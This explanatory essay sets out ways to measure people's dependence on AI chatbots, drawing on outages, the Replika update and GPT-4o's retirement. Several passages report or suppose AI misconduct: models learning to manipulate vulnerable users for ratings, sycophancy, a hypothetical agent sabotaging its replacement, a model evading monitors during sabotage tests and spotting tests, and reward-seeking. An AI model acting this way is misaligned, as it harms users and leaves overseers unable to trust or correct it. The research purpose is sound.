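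A harm that builds up slowly would also be almost invisible in a short trial. If heavier use really lowered well-being by 0.06 standard deviations over a year, at a steady rate, the effect after four weeks would be about 0.0046. With starting scores as informative as those in the ChatGPT trial, the number of people needed in each group for an 80% chance of detecting it is

2 × 0.23 × (2.8 / 0.0046)²,

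or about 170,000. Longer studies are the only practical way to find an effect like that, though an average of 0.06 would matter little to most people unless it came from serious harm to a few.

A year-long study may still start too late to capture the app's early effects. Half of the Character.AI users had been on the app for more than a year at the first survey. If the app had made some of them unhappy in the first few months, their starting scores would already have been lower, and the analysis adjusts for those scores. Surveying people from the week they sign up would avoid this problem.

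The follow-up by Suh and colleagues comes closest to a year-long trial, because the original experiment randomly assigned people either to daily emotional conversations with AI or to their usual habits. A year later, the groups did not differ significantly in loneliness, social connectedness, dependence or problematic use. But the assigned conversations had lasted only five weeks. The groups were also small, with 69 people in one and 45 in the other, so the comparison had at least an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it was about 0.54 standard deviations or larger. A trial with a full year of assigned conversations would need about 400 people in each group to finish for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations.

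## Outages, updates and retired models

Surveys can ask people how they would feel without a chatbot, but people may predict this badly. Watching what happens when the chatbot is unavailable tests dependence more directly. An outage shows what users miss, what they do instead and how soon they recover, which a count of their hours does not. Someone who is restless during a Sunday without ChatGPT but calls his sister and sleeps well is in much less trouble than someone who is still sleeping badly a month after his companion app closed.

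Companies create such tests by accident when they disrupt their services. *Disrupted Companionship* (2026), a cross-platform analysis of users' responses, sorts these disruptions into types. A service can shut down, as the companion app Soulmate did. The underlying model can change while the character keeps its name. A company can also restrict access or topics, as Chai did when it limited visible chat history to 14 days. When SpicyChat's iOS app stopped working, users complained about the inconvenience of having to move to the website. They had lost far less than Soulmate's users, so complaints alone are a poor sign of dependence.

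### When the site goes down

An outage cuts off all access to a chatbot for a few hours, at a time users don't choose. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the UK AI Security Institute studied posts on Character.AI's Reddit forum, which has about 2.5 million members. Members normally wrote about 33 posts an hour. During one outage in June, the rate rose more than thirtyfold, and many posts were negative. Some people described anxiety, depression and restlessness, or said they were losing sleep or neglecting responsibilities.

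The surge in Reddit posts shows that many people noticed the outage. Some probably only wanted to know whether the site was down for everyone, and people who can't use an app also have more time to post. A bank's forum would also fill up if customers couldn't log in. The posts about withdrawal are better evidence of dependence, but the Institute published no count of them, referring only to "large numbers" in its report and "some" users in its web summary.

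Even if each of the roughly 1,000 posts in the busiest hour came from a different person, those people would be only 0.04% of the forum's members. This percentage doesn't measure the rate of dependence, because most members were probably not trying to use Character.AI at the time. It would be useful to compare the share of posts describing withdrawal during outages of several services, including some that aren't conversational.

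One user in *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a study of teenagers' overreliance on companion chatbots, reported "a panic attack after waking up and finding the site unavailable". The researchers add that an outage did not necessarily distress everyone. *Understanding Teen Overreliance on AI Companion Chatbots Through Self-Reported Reddit Narratives* (2025) describes teenagers who felt sad, anxious or incomplete when they tried to quit Character.AI. One felt guilty for having "abandoned" the characters. An outage is less likely to cause this guilt because the user has not decided to leave, so researchers who study only outages may miss part of what makes quitting hard.

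### Replika before and after February 2023

Researchers had linked distress to changes in Replika before its best-known update. Laestadius, Bishop and colleagues (2022), in *Too human and not human enough*, searched the app's Reddit forum for words connected with mental health, such as "lonely" and "panic attack". They analysed 582 relevant posts written by 500 users between 2017 and 2021. Harmful or negative experiences appeared in 218 posts and positive ones in 144, and some posts included both. The search terms favoured posts by people with problems, so these figures can't show whether Replika does more harm than good.

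Laestadius and colleagues define emotional dependence as excessive attachment that continues despite dissatisfaction or distress, which is stricter than needing the chatbot and being upset without it. They found that some dependent users kept using Replika even though it upset them, often because they felt it needed them. Others suffered when they lost access or when Luka, Replika's developer, changed its features.

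On 3 February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could see sexual content. Replika's developer, Luka, then removed erotic role-play for users everywhere. Chatbots that had flirted with their users the day before now replied "let's change the subject".

*Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) compared 3,072 Reddit posts from before the update that removed role-play with 9,721 from after it. Negative posts rose from about 23 a day to 141. But people were posting far more overall, and positive posts also rose, from 24 a day to 60. As a share of all posts, negative ones rose from about 25% to 38%. The researchers also checked the same weeks of 2022, when the negative share barely changed, and a later Replika update, after which it fell slightly. The removal of role-play,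 or the publicity around it, therefore explains the increase much better than the time of year does.

Two of the researchers read 100 posts that software had labelled as sad. In 60, people linked their sadness to changes in their Replika, and in 40 they described losing it entirely. Posts with mental-health terms rose from 4 to 63, or from 0.13% to 0.65% of all posts. Mentions of refunds rose from 3 to 321. Erotic role-play was a paid feature, so many people had an ordinary consumer complaint, whether or not they were also grieving.

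The negative share stayed above its earlier level on every day but one until the data ended on 28 February. On 24 March, Luka let existing users switch back to the old version. The study therefore can't show whether restoring the old version helped, or how quickly people would have recovered without it.

A newer paper in *Nature Human Behaviour* compares this Replika update with the launch of GPT-5 in August 2025. Boles (2026) reports in *Chatbot attachment issues* that De Freitas and his colleagues analysed 54,861 Reddit posts from the 30 days before and after each change. Negative posts rose from 13% to 38% on Replika forums and from 20% to 33% on ChatGPT forums. Expressions of loss increased on both, so this reaction is not confined to apps designed for romance.

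In the newer paper, the share for Replika rises from 13% to 38%, whereas the earlier paper implies a rise from 25% to 38%. The researchers may have classified posts differently. Among posts about losing an attachment, about 20% of those on Replika and 15% of those on ChatGPT also mentioned mental health. These percentages cover only posts that already expressed distress, and De Freitas cautions that mentions of mental health are not clinical assessments.

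### The withdrawal of GPT-4o

*The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) reports that GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model for 451 days. Its removal resembled a series of partial losses more than an outage.

| Date | What changed |
|---|---|
| 13 May 2024 | OpenAI releases GPT-4o |
| April 2025 | OpenAI reverses an update that made the model too flattering |
| 7 August 2025 | GPT-5 replaces GPT-4o, which most users can no longer select |
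| Within days | OpenAI restores GPT-4o as an option after protests |
| September 2025 | OpenAI confirms that ChatGPT may switch models during sensitive conversations, whichever one the user selected |
| 29 January 2026 | OpenAI announces GPT-4o's retirement |
| 13 February 2026 | GPT-4o leaves ChatGPT |

OpenAI changed its mind about the August removal within 24 hours, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*. In its January announcement, OpenAI (2026) said that some paying users had needed more time to move work such as generating creative ideas to another model, and had preferred GPT-4o's warmth. The company said it had since added warmer styles to newer models, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day.

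That 0.1% could still represent about 900,000 people if it refers to ChatGPT's more than 900 million weekly users, but OpenAI did not say which total it used. Thurrott's *OpenAI to Retire Several Older Models From ChatGPT in February* (2026) points out that only paying subscribers could choose a model. If one user in 20 paid, the same figure would mean that 2% of subscribers picked GPT-4o on a given day.

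Neither percentage measures dependence. Some people kept GPT-4o for editing fiction, while others who missed it may not have been able to afford a subscription. After the September change, someone who selected GPT-4o for comfort might also get a different model in those conversations. By February, some of its most attached users may already have given up on it.

Users campaigned on social media with the hashtag #Keep4o to stop GPT-4o from being retired. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English posts on X from 6 to 14 August 2025. About 27% expressed attachment, for example by treating the model as a friend, and 13% described relying on it as a tool. About 6% did both, and most did neither. Among posts that fitted at least one of the study's categories, 66% expressed attachment.

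Many people also objected to having the choice taken away, which someone can do without needing the product. Posts that mentioned the loss of choice were nearly twice as likely as others to use the language of rights (28% compared with 15%), but not significantly more likely to express grief or betrayal.

The posts came from only 381 accounts, about four posts each, so a few determined campaigners could have affected the percentages. Wu collected 61,846 original posts from August 2025 to March 2026 and classified them with GPT-4o mini, a smaller version of the disputed model. Users' reasons again included their relationship with GPT-4o and doubts about its replacement. The larger sample covers more of the campaign but still includes only people who used its hashtag.

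### What people do instead

People who lose a companion often try to get it back. *Emotional Dependency and Parasocial Grief* (Alcívar Ponce, Zambrano Vélez and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 14 studies of companion AI and its alteration or loss. Some users rewrote their prompts to restore the old personality, or saved their chats and recreated the character on another service. Others uninstalled the app, limited their time on it or turned back to other people. *Negotiating Relationships with ChatGPT* (2026), which draws on interviews, a survey and Reddit discussions, describes similar efforts among users of general-purpose assistants, who write behavioural instructions to keep a companion stable through model updates.

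Whether people can move a companion to another system depends partly on what they think the companion is. In a study of the Soulmate shutdown that Lai cites, some users tried to "reincarnate" their companion elsewhere, while those who saw it as bound to the app mourned a death. Many #Keep4o users similarly saw their companion as bound to GPT-4o. One wrote of a companion called Rui that without the model, "he's not Rui".

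How people respond to losing a chatbot could help distinguish kinds of dependence. Someone who moves happily to another chatbot may need a chatbot but not that particular one, while someone who rejects every substitute may be attached to a persona and still manage well without it. Researchers would need to follow both groups over time to tell, and the 14 studies offer little evidence on recovery. The studies also rely largely on people's own accounts and don't use validated scales of distress after a loss.

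### Grief, a worse product or a missing tool

A user who writes "bring back GPT-4o" may have lost a companion, a better writer or part of a working routine. *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (2026), a study of Reddit reactions to new models, includes a complaint about quality from a user who had valued GPT-4o's fiction critiques and said GPT-5 pretended to have read a story. One person in Lai's study had used GPT-4o as a creative partner in a business and called its sudden removal a blow to the business. This person had lost a tool and would have needed time to adapt even if GPT-5 were just as good.

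Questions about mourning distinguish losing a companion chatbot from losing other products better than questions about disappointment do. De Freitas and colleagues had 120 Replika users imagine losing various things and rate their reactions out of 100. The users expected to be as disappointed about losing Replika as about losing their favourite app (both 75). But they expected to mourn Replika more than any other product, at 64 compared with 47 for a favourite brand. Only a pet scored higher for mourning, at 75. The researchers measured mourning by asking users whether they would mourn the loss and whether life would have less meaning. Replika's chief executive helped them post the survey on official forums, so these users were probably unusually keen.

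Two further experiments show that people can mourn a companion even when it has not become a worse product. In one, 302 users of companion apps imagined different updates. Mourning averaged 14 if nothing changed and 21 if the companion became better at understanding language. It rose to 40 if the companion could talk to thousands of people at once and be in love with hundreds of them, although users agreed that this version was technically more capable. In the other experiment, the mourning score was 51 if the companion turned cold and 39 if users could then go back to the old version, which was still higher than for an unchanged companion. All these users were predicting their feelings and might feel differently after a real update.

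A blind comparison would help to show whether a new model is worse than the one it replaced. If users prefer the old model's replies without knowing which model wrote them, the new one has probably lost something they value. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) tested complaints that GPT-4o's successors were colder and, as its title indicates, did not attribute the difference to empathy. Users may still have been right that something was missing, since equally empathetic models can differ in other ways, such as humour.

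| What the person has lost | Useful measure | What should help |
|---|---|---|
| A particular persona | Mourning, and distress that continues with an equally capable substitute | The old persona's return, or time |
| A better product | Preference for the old model in a blind comparison | Improvements to the new model |
| A working tool | Missed deadlines, extra hours or lost income | Time to rebuild the routine |

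People can have more than one of these problems, so researchers should measure all three in everyone. None of them establishes dependence without evidence that the person also felt they needed the chatbot. The farewell choice in the trial by Kirk and colleagues recorded behaviour as well as feelings, but saying goodbye does not show how someone copes afterwards.

### The people who post

The most upset users are the most likely to post. Suppose an update badly distresses 100 of an app's 10,000 users. If half of them post about it on a forum, along with one in 200 of the other 9,900, about 50 people from each group will post. About half the posters will then be distressed, compared with 1% of all users.

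The number of posts on a forum has no clear denominator, because some members may have stopped using the app and most users may never have joined the forum. One person can also post 20 times. Members may also influence each other, since someone who reads a page of posts about grief may describe their own disappointment in the same terms.

Comparing posts from before and after an update shows that the forum changed, but different people may have been posting. De Freitas and colleagues could partly address this with their existing data by following accounts that posted in both periods. Even then, they would not know how these people were sleeping or how many friends they had before the update. De Freitas told Boles that he suspects both users' circumstances and the apps' design contribute to the reactions, but separating the two requires measurements taken before the update.

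### Breaks at random times

Researchers could get those measurements by recruiting users in advance and giving them short breaks from their usual chatbot. For 30 days, adult participants would report their distress, sleep and contact with other people every evening. On two randomly chosen days, they would have no access to the chatbot. On a third, they would get an equally capable chatbot with a neutral manner and no memory of them. Participants would agree to the breaks beforehand without knowing the dates.

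Random timing matters because people who choose their own breaks tend to pick days when they feel strong or have company. Offering a neutral chatbot as a substitute would help separate the effects of losing a persona from those of losing a tool. If a ChatGPT user is anxious without any chatbot but fine with the neutral one, they probably don't need ChatGPT's particular personality. A similar break from a video or music app would show how much of the distress comes from interrupting any daily habit.

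Suppose each person's distress, on a scale from 0 to 100, varies from day to day with a standard deviation of 20 points. With two days of no access and 27 ordinary days, the estimated effect on one person has a standard error of

20 × √(1/2 + 1/27) = 14.7 points.

A rise of 20 points could therefore easily come from two bad days, and it should not be the basis for a diagnosis. The average across many people is more precise. If losing access raises distress by 40 points in one person in 20 and has no effect on the rest, the average rises by 2 points. A study would need about 570 people to have an 80% chance of detecting that rise. Researchers could then repeat the breaks to see whether the same people react badly each time.

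Researchers using a one-day break would also have to record what participants did that day, because someone who spends it on another companion app has not really gone without one. And a one-day break can't reproduce the permanent loss of a companion, because participants know it will be back the next day.

### Who should not take part

A break from a chatbot could be dangerous for someone who relies on it during suicidal crises. Researchers would have to exclude such people, offer human support, and let any participant restore access immediately. They should still count anyone who restores access as part of the break group, since leaving those participants out would remove some of the strongest reactions. The first studies should not include children, because their participation raises harder questions of consent.

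These protections would probably make the study underestimate how common severe distress is, because the most dependent users may refuse to take part or be excluded for their own safety. Researchers could at least ask for permission to record the questionnaire answers of people who decline, along with their reasons. A company should not stage secret outages to avoid this problem, because the outages could do the most harm to the users it most wants to study.

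A company that has already decided to retire a model could learn more about how losing it affects users without causing an additional loss. It could survey consenting users beforehand, randomly assign some of them to keep the model a few weeks longer, and compare the two groups during those weeks. OpenAI gave 15 days' notice of GPT-4o's retirement, which was enough time for a first survey.

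## Signs that a system is making itself indispensable

*Indispensability* means that removing a system has become hard for its users partly because of how the system behaves. The relevant behaviour is anything that keeps people using the system but doesn't help them. Grief over a retired chatbot shows that losing it was hard for users, but the reason may simply be that the chatbot was very good.

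In simplified form,

cost of removal = benefit from the system − benefit from the best alternative left.

Suppose that on a bad evening ChatGPT gives Colin 6 units of comfort, and a call to his sister would give him 5. If he lost ChatGPT, he would lose 1 unit of comfort. That loss would rise to 4 if ChatGPT improved until it gave him 9. It would also rise to 4 if ChatGPT stayed the same but he and his sister drifted apart, so that calling her gave him only 2. Colin is better off if ChatGPT has improved and worse off if he and his sister have drifted apart, but he could give the same answer in both cases to a questionnaire about how much he would miss ChatGPT.

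### Three reasons for needing a system

Colin needs ChatGPT for his spreadsheets because it works faster than he does and makes fewer mistakes. This kind of need grows as a product improves. In May 2026, OpenAI made ChatGPT's default model more accurate and more personal, changes that could increase people's reliance on it, according to Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* (2026). Both changes make the chatbot more useful, but personalisation also makes switching harder, because a rival would have to learn about Colin from scratch.

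People may also need a system because its training or its developer's product targets reward behaviour that brings them back. The system needs no aim of its own for this to happen. Suppose 55% of users return the next day after a reply with a clingy remark, compared with 50% after other replies, and each round of training makes replies more common in proportion to how often users return. The odds of a clingy remark then grow by a factor of 0.55/0.50, or 1.1, each round. If 1% of replies were clingy at the start, the odds after 50 rounds are

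(1/99) × 1.1^50 = 1.19,

which means that 54% of replies are clingy. Real training is much messier, but a small advantage can build up in this way without anyone at the company asking for clinginess or noticing it.

The most worrying possibility is a system that acts in order to stay in use. Its behaviour would only have to depend on what keeps it running, and change when that changes. It would not have to be conscious or afraid of being switched off. Suppose Colin's firm uses an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks by itself, to keep its accounts. If the agent stores them in an awkward file format that no other program can open, the reason is probably just bad design. But if it adopted the format only after processing an email about its replacement, and began sending exaggerated warnings about lost data once an engineer had fixed the format, that would suggest it was acting to stay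 in use.

A system can fit more than one of these descriptions, and training that rewards return visits might eventually produce a system that tries to bring users back. Still, each explanation leads to different expectations.

| What researchers change | If the system is simply useful | If training rewarded return visits | If the system acts to stay in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users get an equally capable system with a neutral manner | They adjust with little distress | Distress may continue | Distress may continue |
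| The developer retrains the system without rewarding return visits | Little changes | The behaviour fades | The behaviour may continue |
| The developer blocks one tactic, such as guilt | There is no tactic to block | Other tactics stay about as common | Another tactic takes its place |
| The reply can no longer affect whether the user stays | There is no discouragement to lose | Discouragement often continues | Discouragement stops |

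None of these results would be conclusive. For example, training could reward discouragement only when it works, and so produce a system that stops discouraging people who can't be persuaded. Retraining could also remove the behaviour from a system that had been acting to stay in use.

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and researchers could look there for plans to retain a user. However, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra can control its written reasoning better than its predecessor could, and that it sometimes evaded monitors when researchers asked it to carry out sabotage. The tests did not concern retaining users, but they mean that innocent-looking reasoning is less reassuring than it used to be.

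Company records would be better evidence of what a developer rewarded. They could show whether a product team had a target for return visits, and whether it launched the chatbot version that met the target even though another version gave better advice.

### What training rewards

Kirk and colleagues measured the rise in relationship-seeking from 2023 to 2025 by giving 100 models the same 100 prompts and having GPT-4.1 score the replies from 1 to 10. Scores rose by 0.95 points a year (95% interval 0.69 to 1.21), or almost two points over two years, about a fifth of the scale.

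Kirk and colleagues suggest that models may already be so sociable because developers typically train them on people's preferences in single conversations, when warmth is most appealing. In the researchers' trial, warm versions lost most of their advantage over cool ones within a month, so a developer who collected ratings only on the first day would overestimate how much people wanted warmth in the long run.

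That explanation is plausible, but the trend doesn't establish it. Developers may have made their chatbots warmer because customers asked for it. Newer models may also write longer replies, which would give GPT-4.1 more friendly phrases to find. Comparing the same model before and after preference training would be a more direct test. The analysis ends in 2025, so it can't show whether the rise has continued.

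In an earlier experiment, described in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained language models on ratings from simulated users in settings such as therapy-style conversation and travel booking. The models reliably learned to win good ratings through manipulation or deception. Even when only 2% of the simulated users were vulnerable to manipulation, models learned to target them while behaving appropriately with everyone else. Additional safety training and using another model to filter out bad replies helped in some settings but led to subtler manipulation in others.

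Those models are old and small by current standards, and the users were simulated, so the experiment can't show how often this happens in commercial products. Its main lesson for measurement is still that a test on typical users could easily miss a chatbot that treats 98 users in 100 well and manipulates the other two. Because the models were rewarded for approval, they could manipulate users without aiming to stay in use.

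Real people also respond well to flattery. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. In experiments with 1,604 participants, some of whom discussed a real conflict from their own lives, a flattering chatbot left people more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also trusted it more, rated its answers more highly and were more willing to use it again.

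If Colin has quarrelled with his sister, a chatbot that takes his side could in two ways increase how much he would lose without it. He thinks more highly of its advice, and his best alternative gets worse because he doesn't apologise to her. It is less certain that people actually come back more often, because the experiments asked whether they would be willing to and didn't track their use over months.

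Models can also learn to please whatever scores them. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark and colleagues, July 2026) found that versions of OpenAI's o3 from later in a training run without safety training sided more with what researchers had taught them their grader wanted than with what users or developers wanted. This would matter more for dependence if a developer's grader favoured replies that keep people coming back.

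### OpenAI's emotional-reliance test

In the original October 2025 version of OpenAI's test, a language model grades the last reply in a difficult conversation. The score is the share of replies that do not break the company's policy on unhealthy dependence, so a perfect score is 1.

OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reported the first results. The August version of ChatGPT's default model scored 0.507 and the October version scored 0.976, so the share of replies that broke the policy fell by about 95%.

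OpenAI built the test around cases where its existing models did not yet give ideal replies, which can exaggerate a new model's improvement. Suppose an old and a new model each reply badly to 10% of difficult conversations, but their failures are unrelated. A tester assembles 1,000 of these conversations, half of which the old model got wrong. The old model scores 50% on this test and the new one scores 90%, although neither is better overall.

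OpenAI's other evidence suggests the October improvement was real but perhaps smaller. OpenAI estimated that replies falling short of its standards on emotional reliance became about 80% less common in actual use. Clinicians who rated replies to difficult conversations found 42% fewer undesired answers than with GPT-4o, though that is an older model than the one in the 95% comparison.

| Date of card | Model | Score | What the score covers |
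|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | GPT-5 Instant, August version | 0.507 | Final replies |
| October 2025 | GPT-5 Instant, October version | 0.976 | Final replies |
| November 2025 | GPT-5 Instant, August version | 0.688 | Final replies |
| November 2025 | GPT-5 Instant, October version | 0.986 | Final replies |
| November 2025 | GPT-5.1 Instant | 0.945 | Final replies |
| November 2025 | GPT-5.1 Thinking | 0.785 | Final replies |
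| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Instant | 0.938 | Final replies |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Thinking | 0.955 | Final replies |
| August 2026 | GPT-5.5 Instant, June version | 0.989 | All chatbot messages |
| August 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.961 | All chatbot messages |
| August 2026 | GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.965 | All chatbot messages |

These scores do not form a single trend. The August version of GPT-5 Instant scored 0.507 in October and 0.688 in OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025), published 16 days later. OpenAI had warned that the new test might change, and a difference that large almost certainly comes from a change in the test rather than in the model.

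The November card also compares test scores with early measurements from actual use, and the two did not always agree. GPT-5.1 Thinking, which reasons before replying, scored slightly lower than its predecessor on the test (0.785 against 0.812) but gave fewer undesired replies in actual use, a result in which OpenAI had high statistical confidence. The test conversations are typically very long and already contain bad replies from earlier models, so the test measures how a model handles a conversation that has gone wrong better than it measures how often a model would cause one to go wrong. By December, the Thinking model's score had risen to 0.955, according to OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025).

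OpenAI later changed the method. For the version in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), a system card from August, a simulated user talks to the chatbot at length and responds to what it writes. The score is the share of all the chatbot's messages that comply with the policy. This is a better way to find problems that develop gradually, but high scores are easier to misread. If 3.9% of GPT-5.6 Sol's messages break the policy and the violations are independent, the chance of at least one in a conversation with 20 replies is

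1 − 0.961^20,

or about 55%. For a model scoring 0.989, it is about 20%. Violations probably cluster in certain conversations, which would make both figures lower. OpenAI found no statistically significant difference between the two models on this test and no increase in undesirable replies about emotional reliance when it tried Sol with real users.

The same card includes a separate test for users under 18, on which Sol scored 0.921. Under OpenAI's stricter rules for teenagers, the model should not engage in romantic role-play or present itself as a substitute for real relationships.

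In September 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on emotional reliance, in both the simulated conversations and the test for under-18s. The smaller GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna showed no significant change from their predecessors in the simulated conversations. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists updates to both smaller models from October, so the September results may not apply to the versions people now use.

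All these scores depend on what OpenAI's policy forbids. In one of the company's examples of a good reply, a user says they prefer talking to AI, and the chatbot encourages them to connect with other people, then asks what makes talking to it feel easier. That question could help the user understand why they avoid people or keep them talking to the chatbot for another half hour, and the score would be the same in either case.

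### Discouraging other people and tools

A chatbot that makes itself indispensable might steer people away from other sources of help. OpenAI's test covers part of this, since a chatbot that told Colin only it understood him would presumably break the policy. Omissions are harder to detect. A chatbot could discuss the custody hearing with him every night for two months without suggesting that he call his sister or a solicitor, and none of its replies would necessarily break a rule.

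Researchers could collect conversations in which a panel of counsellors agrees that someone else should be involved, then count how often the chatbot fails to suggest it. They would also need conversations in which nobody else is needed. Otherwise, a chatbot that always suggested involving someone else would get a perfect score. OpenAI's emotional-reliance test does not cover whether a chatbot discourages people from using other tools. Researchers could measure this by asking for software recommendations when a competitor's product is clearly better.

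The chatbot may be right to discourage Colin from confiding in his sister if she repeats everything to his former wife. To check, researchers could write two versions of each conversation that differ only in whether the sister is discreet. If the chatbot discourages contact only when she is indiscreet, it is giving sensible advice.

### Changing when a user plans to leave

The closest existing evidence for this sign is the tactics companion apps use when users say goodbye. But the audit that found these tactics looked at users who were ending a session, not planning to give up the app, and it had no matching conversations in which the user was staying. A paired test would compare conversations in which the user plans to give up the app with matching ones in which the user is staying.

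Researchers would start with 1,000 conversations on ordinary subjects and make two versions of each. In one, the user would mention a plan to stop using the chatbot at the end of the month, and the other would leave this out. The chatbot would write the next reply to both, and raters would judge whether each reply discourages the user from managing without the chatbot. A reply can do this even when the user has not mentioned leaving, for example by telling them to bring any problem to the chatbot first.

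Suppose raters find discouragement in 9% of replies when the user plans to quit and 4% when the user does not. The gap is 5 percentage points. Treating the two sets of replies as independent, its standard error is

√(0.09 × 0.91/1000 + 0.04 × 0.96/1000) = 0.011,

or about 1.1 points. The 95% interval runs from about 2.9 to 7.1 points, so chance is a very unlikely explanation.

Because each conversation appears in both versions, researchers can also examine the pairs.

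| | Discouraged when staying | Not discouraged when staying | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Discouraged when planning to quit** | 20 | 70 | 90 |
| **Not discouraged when planning to quit** | 20 | 890 | 910 |
| **Total** | 40 | 960 | 1,000 |

In this example, 70 conversations contained discouragement only in the version that mentioned the plan, and 20 only in the version that didn't. The difference is still 5 percentage points, but comparing the two versions of each conversation reduces the standard error to about 0.94 points.

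Researchers should rule out a few innocent explanations. Raters may mistake practical advice, such as downloading old chats before closing an account, for discouragement. Only 110 conversations had a flagged reply, so several people could reread all of them and a sample of the rest. The chatbot may also urge caution about any big decision. To check, researchers could add a third version in which the user plans to cancel a gym membership. If the chatbot argues for keeping the membership just as often, its response has little to do with the user leaving the chatbot. And if a user is in crisis and has no other support, asking them to find some before they leave the chatbot could be good advice.

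Realistic conversations would make the test more convincing. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a suitable method, called deployment simulation. The company takes past ChatGPT conversations from users who allow it to use their data, has a new model rewrite the last reply, and counts violations. When OpenAI tried this with a model already in use, the simulated rates typically differed from the actual ones by a factor of 1.2. Researchers could use the same method for the paired test, adding the plan to quit to the user's last message.

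Realism also matters because models may behave differently in a test. In 8.8% of simulated coding tasks, OpenAI found signs in GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning that it was treating the task as a test, compared with 0.75% for the original work by a mix of models. If a chatbot discouraged people less when a conversation looked artificial, the paired test would understate the gap.

A test with 1,000 pairs can detect only fairly common behaviour. In OpenAI's July simulation, about 0.03% of GPT-5.5's replies and 0.02% of GPT-5.6 Sol's broke the company's mental-health policy. If discouragement were that rare, and rose from 0.02% to 0.03% when users planned to quit, researchers would need about 390,000 conversations in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

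### Why the gap shows a behaviour and not a motive

If the 5-point gap held up under all these checks, it would show that a stated plan to quit makes this chatbot more likely to discourage people from leaving. That would be worth fixing whatever the cause, but four different causes could produce the same 9% and 4%. The chatbot may have learned from novels and forums in which people beg friends to stay. Its training may have rewarded longer conversations. The product team may have instructed it to promote subscriptions, or it may be acting to stay in use.

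Researchers can narrow the possibilities by repeating the test under different conditions. If the gap disappeared when they removed the developer's instructions, those instructions would explain it without any theory about the model's aims. Researchers could also vary whether the user is leaving for a newer version of the same chatbot, a competitor or no chatbot at all. A chatbot that objects only to competitors may have learned to promote its maker's products.

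The most informative variation might involve a user who has already closed their account and has only a few minutes of access left. If the chatbot still pleads with them to stay, it is probably repeating a learned pattern, because pleading can no longer keep them. If it pleads only with people who might change their minds, that fits a system acting to stay in use, though training might have taught it the same distinction. Finding this difference in one kind of conversation would be only weak evidence that the system aims to stay in use. The evidence would be stronger if the chatbot also used new tactics when researchers blocked old ones, did so in tasks unlike any in its training, and continued after the developer stopped rewarding retention.

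### Shrinking ties and skills

People's alternatives to a chatbot, such as their relationships and their own skills, can deteriorate even if the chatbot never criticises them. Researchers can track relationships by using the Lubben scale of social contact or by asking how many hours people spend with others in person. The year-long Character.AI study measured this only once, so it could not show a decline. Evidence about skills is weaker still, since most of it is people's own impressions that their abilities are fading.

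To test whether a chatbot weakens users' skills, researchers could ask people to reconcile a set of accounts without AI before they start using ChatGPT and every six months afterward. They would need a comparison group of people who don't use it, because people also forget skills for other reasons. They could then randomly assign some users to a version that explains each step and others to one that only produces the finished spreadsheet. If only the second group got worse at working alone, the chatbot's way of helping would be responsible. This could happen without anyone intending it, because most people who ask for a spreadsheet only want the finished product.

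Some losses are harmless, and some have other causes. Few people mind that they can no longer do long division, and a person who has moved to a new city will see less of old friends whether or not they use a chatbot. A lost skill matters more if someone will need it when the system fails. A nurse who can no longer check a dose without AI is in a worse position than Colin, who can usually wait until Monday.

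### Distress that grows when the benefit does not

Suppose Colin's distress on days without ChatGPT rises each month, from 10 to 40 out of 100 over a year. He may be getting more from it. If ChatGPT saved him one hour a day at the start and saves him four now, that could explain the rise. If it still saves him one hour and comforts him no better than before, something else has made it harder to give up.

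The trial by Kirk and colleagues comes closest to measuring both dependence and benefit. Separation distress rose without any detectable health benefit from warmth, though mostly in the final week. The results for emotional conversations fit this sign more closely. People who discussed personal matters scored 7.2 points higher on reliance in the first week than those who discussed politics, and 10.1 points higher in the fourth. Over the same month, their ratings of how helpful the conversations were fell relative to those for political conversations, by about 0.28 points a session.

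These people may also have started with the problems that were easiest to solve, which would have made it harder for later conversations to help. Across the whole trial, people with more separation distress were keener on having an AI companion in future, especially if they had used a warm version. That fits a cycle in which use increases demand, but people already drawn to AI companionship could have scored high on both measures.

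A benefit can also be real without growing. A widower may be no less lonely after a year with a companion app, but he might have become much lonelier without it. Researchers need a comparison group without the app to rule this out. They should also measure the benefit each person wants, because a general health questionnaire would not capture four hours saved on spreadsheets. Every few months, they could repeat the random breaks proposed for studying outages to see whether distress was growing faster than benefit.

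### Resisting a replacement

The campaign to save GPT-4o showed that users will organise to keep a model. Researchers can count protest posts, or the share of people who stay on an old model when they have a choice, but they lack a measure of whether the model contributed to the resistance. Developers could search their logs for conversations about a model's retirement and record whether the user or the chatbot raised the subject, and whether the chatbot argued against the retirement without being asked. Helping a user who asks for a petition would not count as a sign, because it is ordinary assistance.

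A chatbot could also increase users' resistance to its retirement without mentioning the subject. Kirk and colleagues found that, on a 100-point scale from tool to friend, people with warm versions rated the AI 14 points closer to a friend than people with cool versions did. After a month, warm versions had also increased belief that AI is actually conscious by about 5 points, although most people still doubted it. A single conversation had no such effect. Someone who believes a model is conscious may oppose its retirement for the model's sake, even if they would cope well without it.

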